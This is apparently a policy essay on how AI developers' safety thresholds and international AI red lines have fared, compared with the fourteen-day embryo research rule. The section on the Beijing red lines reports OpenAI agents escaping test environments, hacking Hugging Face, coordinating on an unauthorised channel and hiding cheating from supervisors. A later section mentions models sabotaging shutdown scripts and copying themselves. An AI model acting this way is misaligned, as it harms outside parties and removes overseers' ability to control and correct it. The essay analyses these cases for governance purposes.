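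The threshold is also much further along than the word "doubling" suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Progress in AI comes from both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so researchers' work has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
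3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on the assumption in the second step.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had doubted Anthropic's handling of this risk for some time. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about how people used the models, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much.

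In August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet accelerating its research by a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR saw the private report and calculated that one set of its figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Both the public and private accounts were accurate, but the public one did not show how close the threshold was.

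In a broader study published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

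The best sceptical argument uses only public data. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that change. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar, so the same training method may have caused it. If so, AI did not cause most of the doubling, and Anthropic hasn't met its own definition. METR had much better data and disagrees, but its reasons are redacted.

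Anthropic made its declaration in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

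Declaring a threshold met based on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, because evidence of faster progress appears after the research has been done. It also makes the decision hard to check, because Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Anthropic had kept the threshold, but its response to meeting it was much weaker than the one it had once promised. Under the March 2025 policy, it would have needed security against state-level attackers and, if it fell short, would have had to stop training more capable models. The 2026 policy instead contains plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from insiders (including AI systems), carry out ambitious security research, and assess models' alignment systematically. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting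 the threshold.

### A delay that no policy required

Twenty days later Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that training its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was roughly what Anthropic had promised in 2023, and for much the same reason, although its policy no longer required it.

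The decision surprised people who had read the October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

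The AI Futures Project, an outside group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Part of the reason is probably that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an early pause followed by an attempt at an international deal.

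Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He instead proposes legislation to pace the whole industry, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

The two to three days measure only the effect on dangerous capabilities. A company that waits six weeks while its rivals keep training also makes a real sacrifice, and the delay is better evidence of restraint than a distant promise would be. But we can learn little from it about thresholds set in advance, because Anthropic chose both the delay and its length at the time.

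### OpenAI and the rivals' clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was below critical. A month later, OpenAI reported a trial with 100 people, half of them biology experts, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement on tasks involved in creating a biological threat.

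OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. It reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical, and specified more clearly what safeguards each required. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, leaving it to usage rules. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the company had quietly cut back its commitment to test customised versions of its models.

Under a new clause, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause better than relaxing the requirements without telling anyone. But the clause still lets the least careful company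 in the industry influence everyone else's standards, and OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions are met.

Three months later, in July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards as a precaution. These included two layers of automatic monitoring and the power to ban accounts. OpenAI did not use the clause about rivals, though doing so could have given it an advantage.

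The cybersecurity threshold was more contentious. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first High model in that area, again as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required, and so of breaking a new California law that holds companies to their published frameworks. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI may have meant that, but if a threshold is unclear, people can find out what it requires only when a model reaches it and the company already has a product to release.

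### Google's two kinds of limit

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", and Google tests for early warnings that a model is approaching one. Google did not expect any model of the time to reach them. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model, knew enough about some steps in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to trigger an early warning, and it released the model with additional safeguards. Google has also extended the framework by adding a level for harmful manipulation. But in February 2025, much as Anthropic did a year later, it described its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

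Google's pledge on weapons was a different kind of limit, because it banned a use of AI regardless of how capable the model was. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. That June Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It could still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

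Google's weapons pledge cost it business from the start. The company let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won the whole contract even without the pledge.

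On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not do with AI. In a joint post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, which does not rule out weapons. Human rights groups objected that Google had replaced a clear prohibition with a general aspiration. Their objection seems fair, because anyone could have checked whether Google was building a weapon, whereas Google itself largely decides whether its oversight is "appropriate".

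### How long the promises had

| Commitment | Set | Treated as reached | Years between | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safeguards for models that may help make weapons | September 2023 | May 2025 | 1.7 | Kept, after a late loosening of the security standard |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Never publicly | – | Dropped after 2.4 years |
| Anthropic: AI doubles the pace of progress | October 2024 | November 2026 | 2.1 | Threshold made more precise, required response loosened |
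| OpenAI: High in biology | December 2023 | July 2025 | 1.6 | Kept |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | December 2023 | February 2026 | 2.1 | Safeguards added, but critics say not all of them |
| Google: help with making weapons of mass destruction | May 2024 | Early warning, August 2025 | 1.2 | Kept so far as the public can tell |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Already possible | 0 | Dropped after 6.7 years |

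The fourteen-day rule was in place for 32 years before anyone came close to the limit, while the AI developers' thresholds had only about two. That left little time for them to gain inspectors, established habits or outside supporters. Google's weapons pledge, which required sacrifices from the beginning, outlasted Anthropic's commitment to pause, which required none when Anthropic made it. Two cases can't settle much, but these don't suggest that commitments last longer when they require no sacrifice at first.

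How much a company stood to lose by keeping each promise fits the results better. Filters that block questions about pathogens annoy few paying customers, and the companies installed them. Stopping work on the next model could put a company behind its rivals, and giving up military contracts meant turning away a very large buyer. Companies dropped both of those promises outright. They didn't need a legislature or a rival to agree, which is consistent with the idea that limits give way sooner when the party they restrict can rewrite them alone.

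The theory did worse on two other points. It predicts that pressure on a limit begins when the limit starts to bind, but Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before then, when it could see the next thresholds coming. Parliament could not have changed the fourteen-day limit that early without a public argument. The theory also predicts that people who give up one limit will settle on another obvious one, such as 28 days instead of fourteen. Anthropic replaced its commitment with reports, reviews and plans, none of which sets a point at which it would have to stop.

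## What has become of the red lines that governments and scientists have drawn for AI?

Most red lines for AI come from people who don't build it and who therefore depend on others to keep to them. Since March 2024, scientists, governments and campaigners have drawn several prominent ones. AI systems have already crossed some of these lines, and others prohibited things that were already possible when they were drawn.

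### Five lines from Beijing

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five limits:

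1. **Copying and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system at least as able as itself also counts.
2. **Power.** No system should act to gain undue power or influence.
3. **Weapons.** No system should make people much better at designing weapons of mass destruction.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm.
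5. **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

No AI system was known to have crossed any of these lines at the time. The signatories wanted tests for each line before there was a meaningful risk of crossing it, and wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. They presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But no government adopted the five lines as law.

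The line on copying was the first to be challenged. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models could make working copies of themselves in at least half of trials. The researchers had told the models to do it and given them the tools. Copying files on a computer one already controls is also far easier than keeping copies running on the internet while people try to delete them. The experiment showed that models had the basic ability that the scientists who drew the line wanted to rule out, but not that anyone had lost control of a model.

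The line on cyberattacks was crossed more publicly. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the United Nations' scientific panel on AI examined the case and found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that there were over a thousand agents and that they were looking for answers to an assignment.

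The scientists' line covers only attacks that cause serious loss, and the accounts of this incident don't include a figure for the damage, so it is unclear whether the agents crossed it. But they did attack a real company without human direction, which was the hard part of the forbidden ability.

The same agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. This falls short of the line on deception, because people found out. It also shows a problem with that line, because a system able to mislead its designers consistently would cross it without anyone recording that it had.

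The line on power is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been crossed. AI agents that break into a company's systems to finish an assignment have taken access nobody gave them, but people could disagree about whether that is "undue" influence. On weapons, developers have been unable since 2025 to rule out that their models could give dangerous help, and have added safeguards on that basis. The line on self-improvement is the only one that clearly has not been crossed. AI now speeds up AI research considerably, but staff still choose the projects and approve the training runs.

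### A promise to draw lines

Two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

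Although that last promise sounds like one of the strongest in this field, the companies agreed only to choose thresholds, so it forbids nothing until a company has chosen one. A company that moves its threshold can still say it is keeping its word. The signatories had named no capability, so it is impossible to say whether the capability to be limited existed in May 2024. About a dozen companies had published a policy by the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, the deadline they had accepted.

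Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with the intent of the Seoul commitments, but nobody was responsible for ruling on whether it broke their terms.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

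The promise not to let computers decide whether to launch missiles came after the technology to do it. Engineers could have wired even a simple computer to launch them decades ago. But presidents have little wish to hand over the decision, so the promise probably didn't stop anyone from doing so.

It is also narrower than people often claim. The leaders spoke only of the decision to use the weapons, but campaigners cite it as agreement that AI must not take "critical command-and-control decisions". A country could let AI interpret radar signals, rank the threats and recommend a response within minutes, and a president who then approved the recommendation would still formally be in control.

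In November 2026, Chinese, Russian and American officials were discussing the role of AI in nuclear command and control before a meeting of their leaders in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026). In their statement of 19 November, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and didn't mention AI.

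The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had reached an understanding of their own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

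The difference between the two versions matters because armies already have weapons that can pick out and strike a target without a person approving each strike. The first version would restrict those weapons now, while the second would leave most of them unrestricted, since a single drone strike is hardly a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

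### An agreement by the end of 2026

Two civil society groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security.

The organisers endorse no particular line but give examples of two kinds. Some concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, impersonating a human, or killing without meaningful human control. All of these were possible in 2025, and governments or companies were already doing some of them. The others concern capabilities of AI systems, such as replicating themselves without authorisation or resisting termination, which had only partly emerged by then.

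Governments may agree to a red line on AI without changing what they do. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. They included China, which had one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. The recommendation was not binding, and China kept its cameras in place.

The organisers called for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, an ambitious deadline that their own timetable would have missed. They hoped that by then the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch them.

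With less than four weeks left, there is no agreement and no sign of one. There has been a lot of talk, some of it at a high level:

- In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN News, 2026).
- In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.
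- On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".
- In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year". The report of this in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream".

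Guterres was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the summit's formal call to action was about investing in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If states met the new target exactly, they would have a framework almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and a framework for managing risk would not have to forbid anything.

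The campaign's organisers held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This list may be the campaign's best result so far, and it is useful for anyone drafting a treaty. But most people who attend such workshops already want red lines, so the list is weak evidence of what the US or China would sign.

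### Ten to the twenty-fifth

Of these lines, only the European Union's is both set in law and expressed as a number. Under its AI Act, which member states approved in May 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) calculations.

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models, but capability is hard to measure and developers can dispute any test. Operations can be counted, and a developer can work out the total before training begins. For most language models it is roughly:

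operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold.

Crossing the threshold is legal, but the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can also argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size.

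When negotiators settled on the figure in December 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models above it. By the Act's approval the following May, a handful were above it. The research group Epoch AI counted more than thirty by mid-2025, and the number must be well above that now. In 2025, researchers at GovAI forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

This was predictable, because the computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about four or five each year. Even at a factor of four, a threshold that matches the largest run when it is set would be only a sixteenth of the computing power used in the largest run two years later.

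The threshold's second weakness is that developers keep getting more out of each operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base of its R1 reasoning model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. When R1 came out in January 2025, it was close to the best American models. The threshold can therefore miss a strong model even as it covers more and more ordinary ones.

The Act's drafters anticipated some of this, and allowed the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk or change the threshold itself without new legislation. The obvious alternative is 10^26, which California uses in its 2025 law on frontier AI. Adopting it would remove many older models from regulation, but also make it easier for a developer with efficient methods to stay below the threshold. No change to the European figure is known to have taken effect.

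The United States first set a line at 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above that size. No known model had reached it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, the first model thought to have exceeded the threshold. Trump was undoing Biden's AI policy as a whole, so the repeal isn't evidence that the threshold had begun to burden anyone. But it removed a limit set ahead of the technology just before that limit would have started to apply.

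### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. According to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and direct the government to seek international agreements to do the same.

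*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines "superintelligence" much more broadly than the word implies, which is something far beyond any present system. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

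The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, a ban that is meant to stop development before it reaches superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that the prohibited abilities include subverting a shutdown command.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill's wording seems to support this objection. Matching people is a much lower standard than surpassing them, and existing models already write software, pass professional exams and diagnose difficult cases about as well as many people in those jobs. As for shutdown, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in 2025 that some of OpenAI's models occasionally sabotaged a shutdown script in experiments, even when told to allow the shutdown.

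A court might read "a broad range" narrowly enough to exclude current models. The sponsors may also accept banning some of them, since Sanders says the technology is already escaping its makers' control and cited the Hugging Face attack when announcing the bill. But if so, they are asking Congress to ban products that companies sell and people use every day, which is much harder than banning something nobody has built. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

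### Which lines bind now

| Line | Drawn | Possible then? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself without human approval and help | March 2024 | No | Still ahead |
| AI able to disempower humanity | September 2026 (bill) | No | Still ahead |
| AI gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | March 2024 | Little sign of it | Binding, since developers can't rule it out |
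| Major military action without a human | November 2026 | Yes | Possible; binding if anyone wants to do it |
| AI decides to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Yes | Possible, apparently unwanted |
| AI copies itself without approval | March 2024 | Not shown | Passed in laboratory tests |
| AI carries out serious cyberattacks alone | March 2024 | No | Passed, or very nearly |
| More than 10^25 training operations | May 2024 | Yes, by a few models | Passed by dozens |

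Of the red lines already crossed, only the European one had a consequence attached. A developer that crosses it acquires duties, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. The Beijing statement required no one to act when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and its signatories had no power to compel action. Governments did react to that summer's incidents. The Security Council met, and in late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The channel helps governments manage the next breakout but does not prohibit one.

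The weapons line is the best kept of the red lines that now bind, since the leading developers have mostly added their safeguards. The understanding on military AI is too new and vague to judge, and it would burden its parties far more if they took the broad version seriously.

The red lines that AI has not yet reached have attracted the boldest proposals but no binding commitments. Governments find it hard to forbid even what nobody can do yet, because developers think AI that improves itself may be only a few years away, or less, and the American and Chinese governments both want to lead when it arrives. In September 2026 Trump did get American technology executives to agree to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. Guterres had warned that month that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for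 global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

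## How far does the embryo case carry over to AI?

Few people have compared limits on embryo research with limits on AI, and most of those who have are British politicians. They usually cite the Warnock committee as proof that a country can settle the ethics of a technology early. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the limits themselves.

### Who has made the comparison

Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, has been making this comparison the longest. In written evidence quoted in a House of Lords committee's 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, she credited Warnock's committee with settling public opinion and giving Britain a balanced system of regulation that benefited both citizens and businesses. A minister, Matt Hancock, told the same inquiry that the embryology regulator was a good model for a planned centre on data ethics. The Lords committee was warier and cautioned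 the government against creating a regulator by accident.

Baroness Harding returned to the idea in a debate on 8 January 2026. She said that the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing AI models, asks what models do, and that somebody also needs to ask what they should do (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 26 January she asked the government for a commission like Warnock's to consider superintelligence. The minister praised the institute's work but did not take up the suggestion (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

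Three days later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, cited the fourteen-day rule in support of an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, backed Baroness Harding's commission but thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. The two peers drew on the same precedent but disagreed about a ban, which suggests that the precedent's appeal lies more in Warnock's inquiry than in her limit.

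Baroness Harding and Lord Hunt made the precedent sound tidier than it was. Both said that embryos could then live for only a couple of days, when the figure was probably five to seven. The committee's report also didn't settle public opinion quickly, since MPs voted heavily for Powell's bill seven months later.

Verity Harding's *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* summarises her book *AI Needs You*, which looks to IVF, the space race and the internet for lessons about AI. Harding, who used to run policy at Google DeepMind, concludes hopefully that scientists, politicians and the public have steered powerful technologies together before. A review in the Morning Star says that she compares Warnock's task with regulating today's language models, and stresses that Warnock produced agreed rules in a hostile political climate.

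Researchers who study AI governance have given much more attention to nuclear weapons than to embryo research, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work. One lesson they draw is that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers a wider range of promising technologies that people delayed or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable.

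### Where the two cases differ

Most differences between the two cases make AI limits harder to keep, although AI is easier to inspect. Some AI limits resemble the fourteen-day rule much more than others.

AI limits have less time to become established before they bind, about two years for the developers' thresholds compared with 32 for the fourteen-day rule. The rule did not need all 32 years, since Britain had put most of its protections in place within seven years of the Warnock Report, but two years is still too short to do the same. However, people who write a limit only two years ahead have a much better idea of what the technology will look like, so their limits should fit it better.

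The embryo rule also has a more reliable measure. An embryo made by fertilisation reaches roughly the same stage by day fourteen in any laboratory, so counting days shows how far it has developed. Training operations can be counted just as easily, but as developers' methods improve, the count gradually stops indicating how dangerous a model is. Counting days also fails for embryo models grown from stem cells, so in this respect they are a closer comparison for AI than embryos are.

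Outsiders may also never learn that a company has crossed a red line. Unlike an embryologist with an unpublished experiment, a company can benefit from a secret model by using it in its own research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

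Only Parliament can change the British limit, while AI companies have rewritten their own policies several times. This is a weakness of company policies rather than of AI limits in general, because a legislature could set AI limits too. In embryo research, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a scientists' own body, also dropped its ban on growing embryos past fourteen days, five years after researchers became able to grow them nearly that long. No legislature is known to have raised a fourteen-day limit.

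The largest difference may be that companies have more to gain from crossing a limit in AI. IVF clinics transfer embryos in their first week, so they have never lost business because of the fourteen-day rule. Some of the proposed AI limits, however, would restrict what AI companies sell. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading labs have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that "holding a model back is expensive".

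How expensive an AI limit is depends on what it covers. Blocking questions about pathogens loses a company few customers, which makes it quite like the fourteen-day rule. Limiting how capable a model may be is more expensive, because the skill that makes a model dangerous is often the skill that people pay for. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Embryologists never had this problem, because giving up research past day fourteen did not affect their work on five-day-old embryos.

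In the January debate Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligent AI would need far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be "much easier to hide". He concluded that a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda to build it first. His claim about hiding is doubtful at present, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

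Training a leading model takes a lot of hardware, whereas an embryologist needs an incubator and a donated embryo. Inspectors would therefore find it much easier to detect a secret attempt to train such a model than an embryo kept into its third week. This advantage could shrink, because better methods may reduce the hardware needed for training, and a copy of a trained model can run on far less than training required.

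Lord Markham's argument about competition is stronger. An embryologist who stops at day fourteen loses little if a rival abroad carries on, but a company or government that believes the winner will take everything has a strong reason not to stop alone. According to Hansard, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. The leading developers are few enough to negotiate with, but any one of them can undermine an agreement.

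The last difference is the effect of a single violation. If a scientist kept an embryo to day sixteen, there would be a scandal and perhaps a prosecution, and the scientist would destroy the embryo. Many people would regard this as a serious wrong, but its effects would not spread, and the rule could survive it. It may be impossible, however, to recall an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, or a dangerous model whose weights have been stolen and copied. This makes limits on AI more valuable and gives rival states a shared interest in them, as Lord Hunt argued about losing control of military systems. But the near-universal compliance that is enough for embryo research would not be enough for the most dangerous AI.

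### Give a reason that will outlast the technology

In 1983 the Warnock committee's staff warned against basing a limit on what laboratories could not yet do. The warning also applies to AI developers. A company that accepts a threshold only because its models are nowhere near it will have no argument for the threshold once its models reach it.

The trouble with this advice is that a good reason for having a limit rarely explains why it should fall at one exact place. AI models' abilities develop gradually, as embryos do. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes a supporter of strict regulation who complained that Britain cannot just keep prohibiting "what is useless" and legalising "what becomes useful". It also quotes Hank Greely, a Stanford lawyer with little enthusiasm for such regulation, who agreed that lines have to be drawn even though human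 development is seamless.

It would be more honest to give separate reasons for having a limit and for where to set it. The harm justifies having a limit, and its position can be partly a convention, chosen because people can see it and agree on it. The Warnock committee didn't separate these reasons and presented day fourteen as a fact of biology, which made the limit easy to criticize.

The advice also needs an exception for AI. A statement that several peers cited in January calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support for building it. The scientific condition rests on a present inability to build such a system safely, since nobody knows how to control one, rather than on an inability to build one at all. That reason for a ban would expire when the danger did, as it should.

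### Use a trigger that anyone can check

Warnock liked the number fourteen because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). Record-keeping may matter more for AI than counting. A developer can log which chips it used, how long they ran and what the safety tests found, and an inspector can examine the logs afterwards.

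Most proposed red lines for AI are much vaguer than the fourteen-day rule. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a general ban on AI that autonomously causes gross harm or evades legitimate human control, but concedes that nobody can apply such words mechanically. Lawmakers and developers would have to turn the ban into rules for each sector that are specific enough for an inspector to check compliance.

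However, the easiest things to check are rarely the dangerous ones. Making a trigger more exact may move it further from the original concern, and developers will aim to stay just below it. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured requiring more transparency.

British embryo law offers a partial answer because it pairs a count of days with a development that matters, the appearance of the primitive streak. An AI law could likewise apply at a set number of training operations or at a worrying test result, whichever came first. A developer with very efficient methods might stay under the count but would still have to pass the test. A developer could dispute the test result but not the count. Such a law would also cover some large but harmless models, which is tolerable if it requires outside testing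 but not if it imposes a ban.

### Decide in advance who may move the limit

Daniel Brison, an embryologist at Manchester quoted by Soni and Baylis, says scientists who seek a longer limit should show that the public supports the research. They must not seem to want the change simply because they can now go past fourteen days. Otherwise, he says, "we risk being accused of changing the rules out of expediency". Matthews and colleagues also want a deliberate process with broad participation before anyone revises the rule.

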